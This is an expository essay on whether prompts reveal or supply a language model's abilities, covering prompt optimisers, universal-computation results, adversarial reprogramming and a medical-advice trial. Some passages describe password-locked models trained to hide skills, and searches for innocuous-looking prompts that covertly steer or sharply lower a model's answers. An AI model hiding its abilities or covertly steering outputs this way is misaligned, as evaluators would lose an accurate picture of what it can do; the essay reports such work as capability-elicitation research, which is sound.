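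Rewording the chosen prompts would expose the trick. Each new wording has an even chance of reversing the reply, so the reply would stay the same across five rewordings only once in 32 times. But a reader who sees only the prompts that worked cannot detect the trick, since each is a reasonable question followed by a correct answer.

Seemingly irrelevant text can influence a model's replies. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for prompts that have no apparent connection to the task but push a model towards a particular kind of answer. Some led models towards correct options. Others led them towards incorrect ones, usually more effectively than a plain instruction to pick the most incorrect answer. The paper also reports a search for prompts that would make a model return an even number, a prime or a number below ten whatever the problem was, and the steering was clearest in the Qwen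 family of models. Someone who knew that an answer was even could use such a prompt to make odd numbers less likely, and nobody reading the prompt would see a hint in it. The paper's own prompts could not contain a separate answer to each problem, because the search was for a single prompt per model, using examples from all the benchmarks.

Prompters can steer a model in ordinary conversation without planning to. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares a model to Clever Hans when a person who knows the solution to a planning problem keeps prompting until the model produces a correct plan. The model guesses, and the person's reactions lead it towards the right answer. Kambhampati credits the person with the result. His broader claim that models retrieve approximate answers and do not reason rests on tests of GPT-4 and older models. His point about credit does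 not depend on that claim, because even a very capable model would look better than it is if someone rejected all its wrong answers.

He recommends letting a program that can check plans do the repeated prompting and certify the final answer. The program also separates right answers from wrong ones, so the success is still not the model's alone. But the checker does not need the solution in advance, so the combination can solve problems nobody has solved yet, whereas a person who can steer the model only because she already has the answer gains nothing when it eventually agrees.

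### A method in the prompt

Kambhampati also asks whether a follow-up prompt adds knowledge about the problem or just urges the model to try again. A prompt can add a great deal without containing any answers. Suppose a model gets two-digit sums wrong until someone adds these instructions:

> Write one number under the other. Add the right-hand digits. If they make ten or more, write down the last digit and carry 1. Then add the left-hand digits and anything you carried.

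Current models need no such help, but addition is a useful example because the method is short and familiar. Given 27 + 34, the model adds 7 and 4 to make 11, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 2, 3 and 1 to make 6, so the answer is 61. If 27 becomes 28, the same steps give 62, and if the original sum is written with the word "plus" instead of the sign, they still give 61. The output therefore passes both parts of Harding and Sharadin's test, although the prompter supplied the method.

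The instructions work even if she doesn't know the answers. She can write them before she has seen any of the sums, and they will work for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57" gives the right answer for only 38 of those pairs.

Harding and Sharadin require success only under *some* background conditions, so a model does not have to succeed without the prompt that helps it. A stricter test might require the model to succeed after the method is deleted from the prompt, since the deletion leaves the numbers unchanged and so seems irrelevant. A model that borrowed the method would fail this test, because it would go back to giving wrong totals. But Flash-Lite would also fail whenever it needed the second copy of the text, which contains no method.

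A better way to find out what the instructions contribute is to put a mistake in them. If the prompt says not to carry, 27 + 34 comes to 51. A model that answers 61 anyway has another way of adding. If it answers 51, it is following the prompt, as Hans followed the questioner's posture when it disagreed with the sum. It may still have a method of its own, because a model that can add may also obey a bad instruction.

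The model deserves some credit, because carrying out a method is itself an ability, and many things lack it. UNIFORM, which picks its text at random, would do no better with the instructions than without them, and Hans would still tap until someone moved. The model has to find the right digits, determine whether their total has reached ten and keep track of the carried 1. It does this for each new sum, and the prompter may not know in advance what the sums will be.

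A person or model can also have an ability when the method came from someone else. We say a pupil can add once she has learned column addition from her teacher. A trained model learned its methods from text that other people wrote, and few would say it therefore lacks the ability. But the pupil can use the method the next day without her teacher, while the model in this example needs someone to supply the instructions again in the next conversation.

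The test therefore supports the claim that the model can carry out column addition when it has the instructions, but not the claim that it can work out how to add. People who ask whether a model "can solve" a problem often want to know whether it can work out a method itself, especially when nobody has a method to give it.

Harding and Sharadin's condition does not distinguish between these claims. They introduce it to exclude strategies in which the model just repeats information from the prompt, and the model in the example doesn't do that, because the instructions contain no totals. Even a prompt containing a complete table of the 8,100 sums would satisfy the condition, because the model would look up a different row if the numbers changed and the same row if only the phrasing changed. The table would be useless for three-digit numbers, though, while the column method needs only small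 changes to work for numbers of any length.

### One transformer and every computable task

A theorem about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, shows how far a borrowed method can go. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that a single transformer of fixed size can compute anything that any computer can, provided it gets the right prompt. More exactly, there is a transformer $\Gamma$ such that for every computable function $\varphi$ there is a finite prompt $\pi_\varphi$, and for every input $x$ on which $\varphi$ is defined,

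$$\mathrm{readout}\big(\mathrm{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \mathrm{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x)$$

The dot joins two pieces of text. $\mathrm{tokenize}$ turns the input into tokens, $\mathrm{generate}_\Gamma$ is the text the transformer produces, one token at a time, and $\mathrm{readout}$ extracts the final answer from that text. The transformer is chosen first and stays the same for all functions. The prompt is chosen second and depends on the function but not on the input, so one prompt for addition has to work for every pair of numbers, however long.

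The prompt is a program written in a very simple language for an imaginary machine. The machine has two endless tapes, A and B, divided into cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, and a reading head on each tape. An instruction can move a head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, halt the machine, or jump to another instruction depending on what the current cell holds. Qiu and colleagues show that such programs can compute every computable function.

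For example, the following program turns a single 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The machine stores an input of 0 as the two cells 10 and an input of 1 as 11, to distinguish a 0 in the input from blank tape. The head begins on the first of the two cells.

| Number | Instruction | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move right on tape A | `AR` |
| 1 | If the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 4 | `A? + + + @` |
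| 2 | Write 1 | `A1` |
| 3 | Halt | `#` |
| 4 | Write 0 | `A0` |
| 5 | Halt | `#` |

The three plus signs mean "three instructions further on". Counting out the distance like this avoids having a separate token for every possible jump, and the whole system uses 23 tokens.

If the input is 0, the second cell holds 0, so the machine does not jump. It writes 1 and halts with 11 on the tape, which stands for 1. If the input is 1, the machine jumps to instruction 4, writes 0 and ends with 10, which stands for 0.

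The transformer has no tapes, so it writes down each step as it goes, for example that a head moved right or that a jump did not take place. This record is enough to work out where the heads are and what the cells hold. The input is also given as a record of steps, imaginary ones that wrote it on tape A. The written steps are essential. Earlier work that Qiu and colleagues cite showed that without them, transformers cannot even tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

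The prompt contains the method, and the transformer carries it out. Qiu and colleagues rule out three ways in which the result might have been trivial. The transformer cannot have memorised all the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it has a finite number of parameters. The prompt cannot list all the answers, because it is finite and the possible inputs may be endless. The steps that encode the input and extract the output cannot be computing the functions themselves, because they run too quickly to do that in general.

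They also point out that older theorems imply that such a transformer exists. They add a simple construction and bounds on the resources it uses. A computation that takes a Turing machine $t$ steps takes the transformer at most on the order of $t \log t$ written steps, so the simulation is not hopelessly slow in principle.

Suppose a model can do X whenever some prompt would make it do X reliably. Then $\Gamma$ can do every computable task. It can play chess as well as the best chess program and translate as well as the best translation software, since someone could put either program in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's extra condition does not prevent this. $\Gamma$'s output changes when the input changes in a way that calls for a different answer, and it stays the same when someone adds a harmless step to the program, such as moving a head left and straight back.

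The rule gives stranger results for single questions, such as an unsettled yes-or-no question in mathematics. One short program always outputs "yes", another always outputs "no", and one of them is right. So some prompt makes $\Gamma$ give the correct answer, even if nobody can tell which prompt it is. The prompter is in Lizzie's position with a two-button panel, where each button fixes the answer in advance, as "Whatever I ask, output 57" does.

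A new laptop is universal in much the same sense, because it can run whatever program its owner installs. We wouldn't call two laptops equally good at chess before either has a chess program. If every prompt counted, comparing the abilities of universal transformers would be just as uninformative, because each would have every computable ability.

Asking who could have written the prompt is more promising than limiting its length. A length limit would not solve the problem, because column addition can be explained in a few sentences. Anyone can paste a question in twice, even without knowing the answer, but writing the chess prompt for $\Gamma$ requires a chess program. Harding and Sharadin leave room for a restriction of this kind when they discuss abilities in a particular deployment, where only the conditions that users can actually vary may vary. A claim about ability then depends on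 who the users are and what they know, as the relative view holds.

### From the theorem to trained models

Qiu and colleagues chose $\Gamma$'s weights by hand, rather than by training, so that it would execute these programs. Its attention mechanism, the part that retrieves information from earlier tokens, uses only the best matches, whereas ordinary models spread attention over many tokens. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, although the precision needed grows slowly, and allows the written record to be as long as the computation requires. It gives no reason to expect that training on human text would produce such weights, or that an ordinary model could follow a long program without error.

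Two other studies do concern trained models. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, worked with a Lag system, a simple computer that operates on one string of symbols. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the symbols at the front of the string, adds the symbols that rule gives to the end, and drops the first symbol. They found a list of 2,027 rules that is enough for any computation. They also found a single system prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so its responses did not vary between runs. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports the same kind of result for a version of Meta's Llama 4, with a list of 1,857 rules.

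These results make it harder to dismiss the problem with counting every prompt as a peculiarity of a hand-built network. They still do not show that either model is good at anything people would normally ask of it. The model only has to apply one small rule at a time, and the string that someone supplies contains everything that makes the computation a game of chess or a tax return. That string may be far longer than the model can read at once, so both studies use an extended form of text generation in which a window moves along it. To do a useful task this way, a person would first need a program for it, and neither study provides a way to find one.

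## Automated search for a prompt

A prompt optimiser is a program that tries many prompts and keeps the best. When it raises a model's score, the search may have found a way to reach an ability the model already had, or it may have put something the model lacked into the prompt.

### From "Let's think step by step" to the first optimisers

People wrote the best-known prompt in this line of work. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer and gave the models no worked examples. The sentence significantly improved results on arithmetic, symbolic puzzles such as keeping track of coin flips, and other logical reasoning tasks.

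The same five words suit all these tasks, so they cannot contain the method for any of them. The methods must have come from the model. The words get the model to write out intermediate steps, which transformers need for some computations. Kojima and colleagues took the result as a hint that large models had untapped abilities, which fits the model view.

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used a language model to write prompts. Their Automatic Prompt Engineer generated candidate instructions and selected among them. The selected instructions worked as well as human-written ones, or better, on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

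*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which searches for prompts in a loop. The program gives a model the earlier prompts with their scores, the model proposes new ones, and the program scores these and adds them to the list. OPRO's best prompts beat human-designed ones by up to 8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by up to 50% on tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a harder collection. With one version of Google's PaLM 2, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which contains no more mathematics than the original.

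### How a current optimiser works

More recent optimisers write much longer prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that has a language model read a record of what went wrong before it revises the prompt. GEPA starts with a simple prompt, a set of training problems, a separate set of validation problems and a limit on the number of runs. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a prompt to improve.** GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and notes which of them score best on each validation problem. A prompt that leads on many problems is more likely to be chosen, but one that leads on a single hard problem also has a chance.
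2. **Try it.** The system runs the prompt on three training problems. It records the model's reasoning and output, the score, and written feedback, such as which documents the model failed to find.
3. **Revise it.** A language model reads the prompt and this record, works out what caused the failures and writes a new version.
4. **Test the revision.** If the new version does no better on the same three problems, GEPA drops it. Otherwise GEPA scores it on all the validation problems and adds it to the pool.

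When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation problems. Across four benchmarks, GEPA's way of choosing which prompt to revise gained about 12 points on average, compared with about 6 for always revising the current best prompt.

The questions in HotpotQA, one of the benchmarks, require information from more than one Wikipedia article. After a first search, the model has to write a second search query. The starting prompt only told it to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version fills most of a page. It tells the model to search for whatever the first search missed, and it gives examples. In one, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

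Agrawal and colleagues then tested the final prompts on problems that had not been used to write or choose them. The table gives the percentage scores before and after the search.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 38.0 → 69.0 | 42.3 → 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 46.3 → 51.7 | 35.3 → 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 78.6 → 94.5 | 80.8 → 91.9 |
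| IFBench (obeying exact instructions) | 47.8 → 52.7 | 36.9 → 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 → 59.3 | 27.3 → 32.0 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 58.2 → 64.1 | 48.7 → 52.0 |
| Average | 53.0 → 65.2 | 45.2 → 54.9 |

Some of these differences are based on few problems. The AIME test has only 30, each asked five times, so GPT-4.1 Mini's gain of ten points is 15 more correct answers out of 150. Both models are also much weaker than the current best models, which may gain less from detailed instructions.

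For comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful outputs more likely. This training raised the model's average score by 3.7 points, while GEPA raised it by 9.6, although the training did better on AIME. So a new prompt can change a model's performance more than some kinds of retraining, which makes it harder to assume that training creates abilities and prompts only reveal them.

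The HotpotQA prompt seems to do some of each. The starting prompt never mentioned what the second query was for, and a person who had only that prompt would probably have written poor queries too. Telling the model the purpose of the task lets it use a skill it already has. In GEPA, the revising model is also instructed to write down any general strategy that worked, and specialised facts about the task, because the model that does the task later may not know those facts. This part of the prompt is meant to supply what the model may lack, and much of it comes from the training problems and their feedback, and so from the people who wrote the answers and built the scoring.

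### How a search can succeed by luck

A search that tries enough prompts will find some that score well by accident. Suppose an optimiser tries 1,024 wordings on the same 20 yes-or-no questions, and that the model has no idea of the answers. Each wording has an even chance of getting each question right, independently of all the others. The chance that a particular wording gets 17 or more right is

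$$\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{1140+190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.13\%$$

This is about one in 776, but the search has 1,024 chances. The probability that at least one wording scores 17 or more is

$$1-(1-0.00129)^{1024} \approx 73\%$$

The optimiser will therefore probably return a prompt that scores at least 85%. On new questions, that prompt's expected score is still 50%, and its chance of getting 17 or more out of 20 is again about one in 776. The optimiser uses the same wording for all 20 questions, so this isn't cheating, as it was when the prompter reworded each question until the reply was right. Even so, reporting the best score is enough to mislead readers.

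Real wordings are less independent than this, so a real search has fewer separate chances to produce a high score by luck. Luck also matters less when there are more questions. With 200 questions instead of 20, the best of the 1,024 wordings would typically score only a little over 60%.

A held-out test removes the problem, provided that the researchers do not change the prompt after seeing the result. If they do, the test questions become part of the search. GEPA therefore uses three sets of problems. The model that revises the prompts learns from the first set, and the program chooses the prompt that scores highest on the second. Only the score on the third set is unaffected by luck in that choice.

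The test measures success only on the kind of problem it contains. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes an example. Researchers found that GPT-4 could work with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues later showed that GPT-4 could do this for the shifts people commonly use online, such as 13, but performed much worse on others. Testing GPT-4 on new messages with a shift of 13 would have confirmed that the first result was no accident, but would not have revealed how narrow the ability was.

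People who only want a particular problem solved may not need a held-out test. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA directly on the tasks they wanted done, including writing efficient code for an AMD chip. With up to ten rounds of correction, GPT-4o's programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, and with GEPA they used 30.52%. A fast program is useful however many prompts it took to produce. But GPT-4o achieved the higher figure with the help of a long search on those tasks, so the figure is not an estimate of GPT-4o's score on a new task.

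So when a prompt passes a proper held-out test, the model with that prompt can do problems of that kind. But the test doesn't show who devised the method. A model with no method of its own for addition would still pass if the prompt contained the instructions for column addition. Two experiments show that real successes can have very different origins.

### Models with a skill locked behind a password

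It is usually hard to tell whether a model had an ability before someone found the right prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding skills themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The hidden skills were writing code, explaining mistakes in code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions.

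The password contains no information about programming or mathematics, so it is a very clear example of a prompt that reveals a skill without supplying it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt can elicit it, meaning a prompt that does not itself provide the capability. If the task is to translate single words from French, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

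They then tried to recover the skills without the password. They used further training for this, and did not search for prompts, because they had made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompting. When they had good sample answers to train on, recovery was often easy:

- For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred.
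- Examples from one area often restored the skill in other areas too, even when each area had its own password.
- Examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, brought back only part of the performance.

One sample program cannot teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out a skill the model already had. The researchers know this because they hid the skill themselves; with an ordinary model, it would be a plausible guess.

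When they had no good examples, they rewarded the models for correct answers, which is closer to the position of an optimiser that has only scores. This recovered most of the skill at writing and criticising code. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. A prompt optimiser faces the same difficulty if all its candidates score the same. The locked model had the mathematical skill all along, so a failed search is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

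These locks are artificial, and skills hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a small-scale version of the experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards.

A search can also hide a skill in an ordinary model. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it look for harmless-looking additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the AIME problems. It found a prompt with a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that lowered the score from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the answer placeholder copied from the formatting instructions instead of a number. The model had misread an instruction about where to put the result, so the lower score is weak evidence that it had lost its mathematical ability.

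### Image classifiers that read digits

In the second experiment, the networks did not have the skill beforehand. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took six networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and made them do unrelated tasks without changing their weights. They placed a small image, such as a handwritten digit, in the middle of a large coloured frame and assigned each digit one of the photograph categories. They then repeatedly adjusted the frame to make the network give the right category as often as possible. In another task, the networks counted squares, and the category "white shark" stood for three.

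The frame is a prompt in the broad sense, an input that somebody else chose. It stays the same for every digit, so it cannot contain the answers. The six networks clearly passed a held-out test, correctly classifying 95 to 98% of digits not used in the search. They did almost as well when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, so that the digits no longer looked like pictures of anything.

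To find out how much the networks' training contributed, Elsayed and colleagues repeated the search on networks with random weights. Five of the six reached only 10 to 45% accuracy, and the sixth reached 93%. Guessing would give 10%. The researchers concluded that the original training was important, but warned that random networks might do badly for a simple technical reason, such as poorly scaled weights.

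Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, followed up this suspicion. They fed 50 images of random noise through each untrained network and used the results to set the layers that keep the signals inside it to a sensible scale. The weights stayed random. Accuracy then ranged from 72 to 92%. Four networks appear in both studies:

| Network | Trained on photographs | Random weights, 2018 | Random weights, rescaled, 2022 |
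|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

The last column is not exactly comparable with the others, because Englert and Lazić blended the digit with the coloured image instead of framing it. Still, untrained networks closed most of the gap that had seemed to be due to training. The networks' training on photographs apparently contributed little to their reading of digits. Most of the credit goes to the search, which used tens of thousands of labelled digits to tune about 266,000 numbers in the frame.

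The network still contributes to the result. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if the network only added up its inputs with fixed weights, a frame could push every image towards one category or another but could not change how it processed the digit. The frame works because the network combines the frame and the digit in more complicated ways, which a network with random weights can also do. Digits are easy to classify, though, and learned weights may matter more for small photographs of animals and vehicles. The trained networks reached only 59 to 69% accuracy on those, and neither study reports how random networks do on them.

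The locked models and the reprogrammed classifiers can both succeed on new problems, but for different reasons. One way to tell such cases apart is to run the same search on a system known to lack the skill. Random networks with a tuned frame classify digits nearly as well as trained ones, but nobody would expect "Let's think step by step" to make a language model with random weights produce correct sums.

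Another clue is how much information the search could have added. Choosing one of 1,024 fixed wordings adds no more information than answering ten yes-or-no questions, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If none of the wordings contains a method and the model still solves thousands of varied problems with the chosen one, the skill must have been in the model. A frame with 266,000 adjustable numbers can hold much more information. GEPA's page of instructions is somewhere in between, so people have to read it to see what it adds.

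### Models that write their own prompts

The case for crediting the model looks strongest when the model wrote the prompt. One of GEPA's runs used only Qwen3 8B. Some copies of the model attempted the problems, and another copy read the results and wrote new instructions for those copies. Within a task, one copy often worked from text that another had written. On HotpotQA, for example, one copy summarised the documents from the first search and another used the summary to write the next query. People wrote the software that controlled when each copy ran.

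Models also do some of this without an optimiser. According to Holtzman and Tan, models did better when asked to reason step by step, and developers then built such reasoning into the training of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Users of these models don't need to know the sentence that users in 2022 had to include in their prompts.

This suggests that a success should count as the model's own if the model could have found the prompt itself. This rule has the advantage that it doesn't matter who typed the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself and gave them to GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average rose by 9.0 points. Prompts from GPT-4.1 Mini's own search raised it by 12.2. Since GPT-4.1 Mini could find prompts at least as good for itself, the rule would count the 9-point gain as its own, even though another model wrote the prompts.

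But "could have found" is itself a claim about ability, and it is unclear unless we specify what help the model would have. With unlimited attempts, even a program that types at random could find any prompt. Qwen3 8B had between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark, along with training problems and a scorer that people had built. A model answering a single question in an ordinary conversation usually has none of these, so its success after a search does not show that it could have found the prompt in such a conversation.

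The help looks less suspicious in the AIME test. GEPA used 90 problems from the 2022 to 2024 competitions to write and choose the prompt, which was then tested on the 2025 problems. Human contestants prepare in much the same way, by working through past papers and checking the solutions, and when they do well we don't credit whoever wrote those solutions. Unlike the model, though, a contestant keeps what she has learned, as did the pupil who learned column addition.

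Models differ in how well they can optimize prompts. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* used some of the largest models of its day. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which tried the method on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and on Gemini Pro, is subtitled "The Limitations of Small-Scale LLMs as Optimizers". Qwen3 8B is close in size to the smallest of those Llama 2 models. Its success with GEPA a year later may be due to better training, the written feedback, or both.

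A model's ability to find the prompt can count in favour of giving it credit, but the rule also fails in reverse, because a model's inability to find the prompt does not show that someone else supplied the skill. A password-locked model has little chance of guessing an arbitrary password, yet the hidden skill is certainly its own.

With these limits, the evidence from GEPA suggests that Qwen3 8B can write instructions that raise its score on new HotpotQA questions from 42% to 62%, given 150 training questions, another 300 for choosing between prompts, a scorer and several thousand runs. The experiments do not show whether it could do the same without the scorer.

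## A medical-advice trial with ordinary users

Someone with a worrying symptom types what seems relevant, reads the reply and decides what to do, without a scorer or thousands of trial prompts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The Oxford-led team compared people who used a language model with people who did not, and also gave the same cases directly to the models.

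Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including some irrelevant details. The doctors revised the text until they all agreed on the right kind of care. Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five options, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and named every condition that influenced their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers marked a response correct if it named at least one of these conditions.

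The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most turned to a search engine or a website they trusted, often that of the National Health Service. Between August and October 2024, the researchers collected 600 responses from each group. Each participant judged at most two scenarios.

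Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often. It was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds, but still did so less than half the time.

The models did far better at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario:

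| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right service, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right service in 56.3%. The first figure may be slightly inflated, because an answer counts as correct if any one of its conditions is on the doctors' list. A model that lists several conditions therefore has more chances to be right than the participants, who listed 1.33 on average. Llama 3 chose the right service less than half the time, and its lead over its own users was small enough to be due to chance.

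### Where the right answers were lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario and about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. The participants named one in under 34.5% of their final answers. So in at least a third of all conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant did not name one.

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 transcripts, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

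Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from a bleed around the brain. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, and the messages were very similar. But only one participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, so the model received slightly different facts. Leaving out a symptom changes the query as well as its wording, whereas doubling Flash-Lite's prompt left the query the same.

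The models also made mistakes. Two replies focused on one term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In two other conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. One participant got part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though all the participants lived in the UK.

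Participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were on it, so they did only slightly better than they would have by picking from the model's suggestions at random. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some participants did well, though. One whose scenario described the pain of a kidney stone noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right answer.

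### Simulated users

Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, so Bean and colleagues checked whether testing with them would have revealed the problem. They had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use lay language, pretend to have no medical knowledge and get help from the model being tested.

These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right service in 57.3%, well above the figures for people. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results on a scenario only weakly predicted which service real participants would choose, and did not predict whether real participants would name a relevant condition.

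One likely reason is that telling a model to have no medical knowledge does not stop it from using its information about which symptoms matter. GPT-4o playing a patient is another kind of prompter, and a better one than most people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a framework for comparing simulated users with real ones, which researchers could at least use to measure the difference before anyone relies on the simulation.

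Exam scores were no better at predicting how users would do. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all about conditions relevant to the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

### The doctors as prompters

The trial illustrates how a claim about a model can be true while the matching claim about its users is false. Judging by its 94.7% score, GPT-4o can name a relevant condition, but members of the public cannot reliably name one using it.

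The model also had a prompter in the test where it scored 94.7%, although Bean and colleagues call this the score of the model alone. Doctors had decided which symptoms to include and had revised the text until the right kind of care was clear to a trained professional. The researchers also put their two questions in separate prompts, because in early tests the models were less likely to keep to the multiple-choice format when given both at once. So the comparison is between two groups of prompters, one of which had medical training and time to revise.

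On the relative view, the two results are consistent. The models can name a relevant condition when doctors write up the case, but do so less reliably when members of the public describe it. The models' ranking may also depend on who prompts them. Command R+ came last when given the full scenarios and first in conversation with users. But the margins of error in conversation were about six points either way, so the reversal could be due to chance.

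A defender of the model view can reply that the participants gave the model poor conditions for using its ability, like the dimmed lights in the example of Kevin and his vases. This reply is persuasive for the gallstones conversation, because no doctor could make the diagnosis from such a message either, and nobody would conclude that doctors can't recognise gallstones. It is less persuasive where the participant described the symptoms adequately and the model still went wrong.

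The results are awkward for the pair view. People with a model did worse at naming medical conditions than people without one, and much worse than the model did with the doctors' text. This could not happen in Naumov and Tao's logics, because there a group knows at least as much as each of its members. The participants had read the whole scenario and the models had the medical knowledge, but neither gave the other enough of this information. A model and its user can share an ability only if they can exchange the information each has.

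The scenario given to participants was itself a good prompt. Anyone who typed it out in full would have given the model nearly the same input as the researchers did, and this option was much easier to find than Lizzie's seventh button. A person who is ill at home has no such text, so she has to notice the relevant facts herself and work out which to mention. But she also has more reason to keep asking than someone paid £2.25 to think about an imaginary illness. The trial could therefore make ordinary users look either better or worse than they are.

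### The questions the models did not ask

Bean and colleagues point out that doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. A user's omission does not count against the claim that a model can identify a condition from a good description. But advising patients includes finding out the missing facts, so a model that doesn't ask for them has failed at that task.

In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) report how two experts rated the models in twelve of the longest conversations from the same trial. The experts used an instrument for assessing how applicants to medical school deal with patients. The models were generally polite but structured the conversations badly, and the experts rarely saw one ask targeted questions at the right time. In one conversation, the participant reported months of severe abdominal pain and recent vomiting,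 then asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day. Both times the model replied that it could not find the information. The participant had asked the right question, so the failure was the model's. Twelve long conversations about two scenarios are a small and unusual sample, but Bean and colleagues' wider reading of the transcripts supports the same conclusion.

More recent models ask more questions, but often too late. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients whose first messages were short and vague (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). One patient wrote that they were throwing up, maybe from food poisoning. The script revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, a potentially dangerous combination. None of the three models asked about long-term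 illness or regular medicines in its first reply. In 9 of the 12 conversations across all four patients, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions.

Many of those replies also contained questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, gives a reason why this may not be enough. If a user says only that she feels dizzy, the chatbot should ask for more information, but she may overlook a question at the end of a long reply.

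Hua and colleagues then added an instruction that told the models, before giving any advice, to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency. The number of conversations that began with home-care advice fell from 9 to 0. The instruction contained no facts about the four cases, so the models evidently could hold back their advice. But it listed the kinds of things to ask about, such as age, severity and timing, so it supplied part of the method. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient the decisive question, about illness or medicines, in its first reply. Each model went through each case only once per condition, so the counts demonstrate that this can happen but do not estimate how often.

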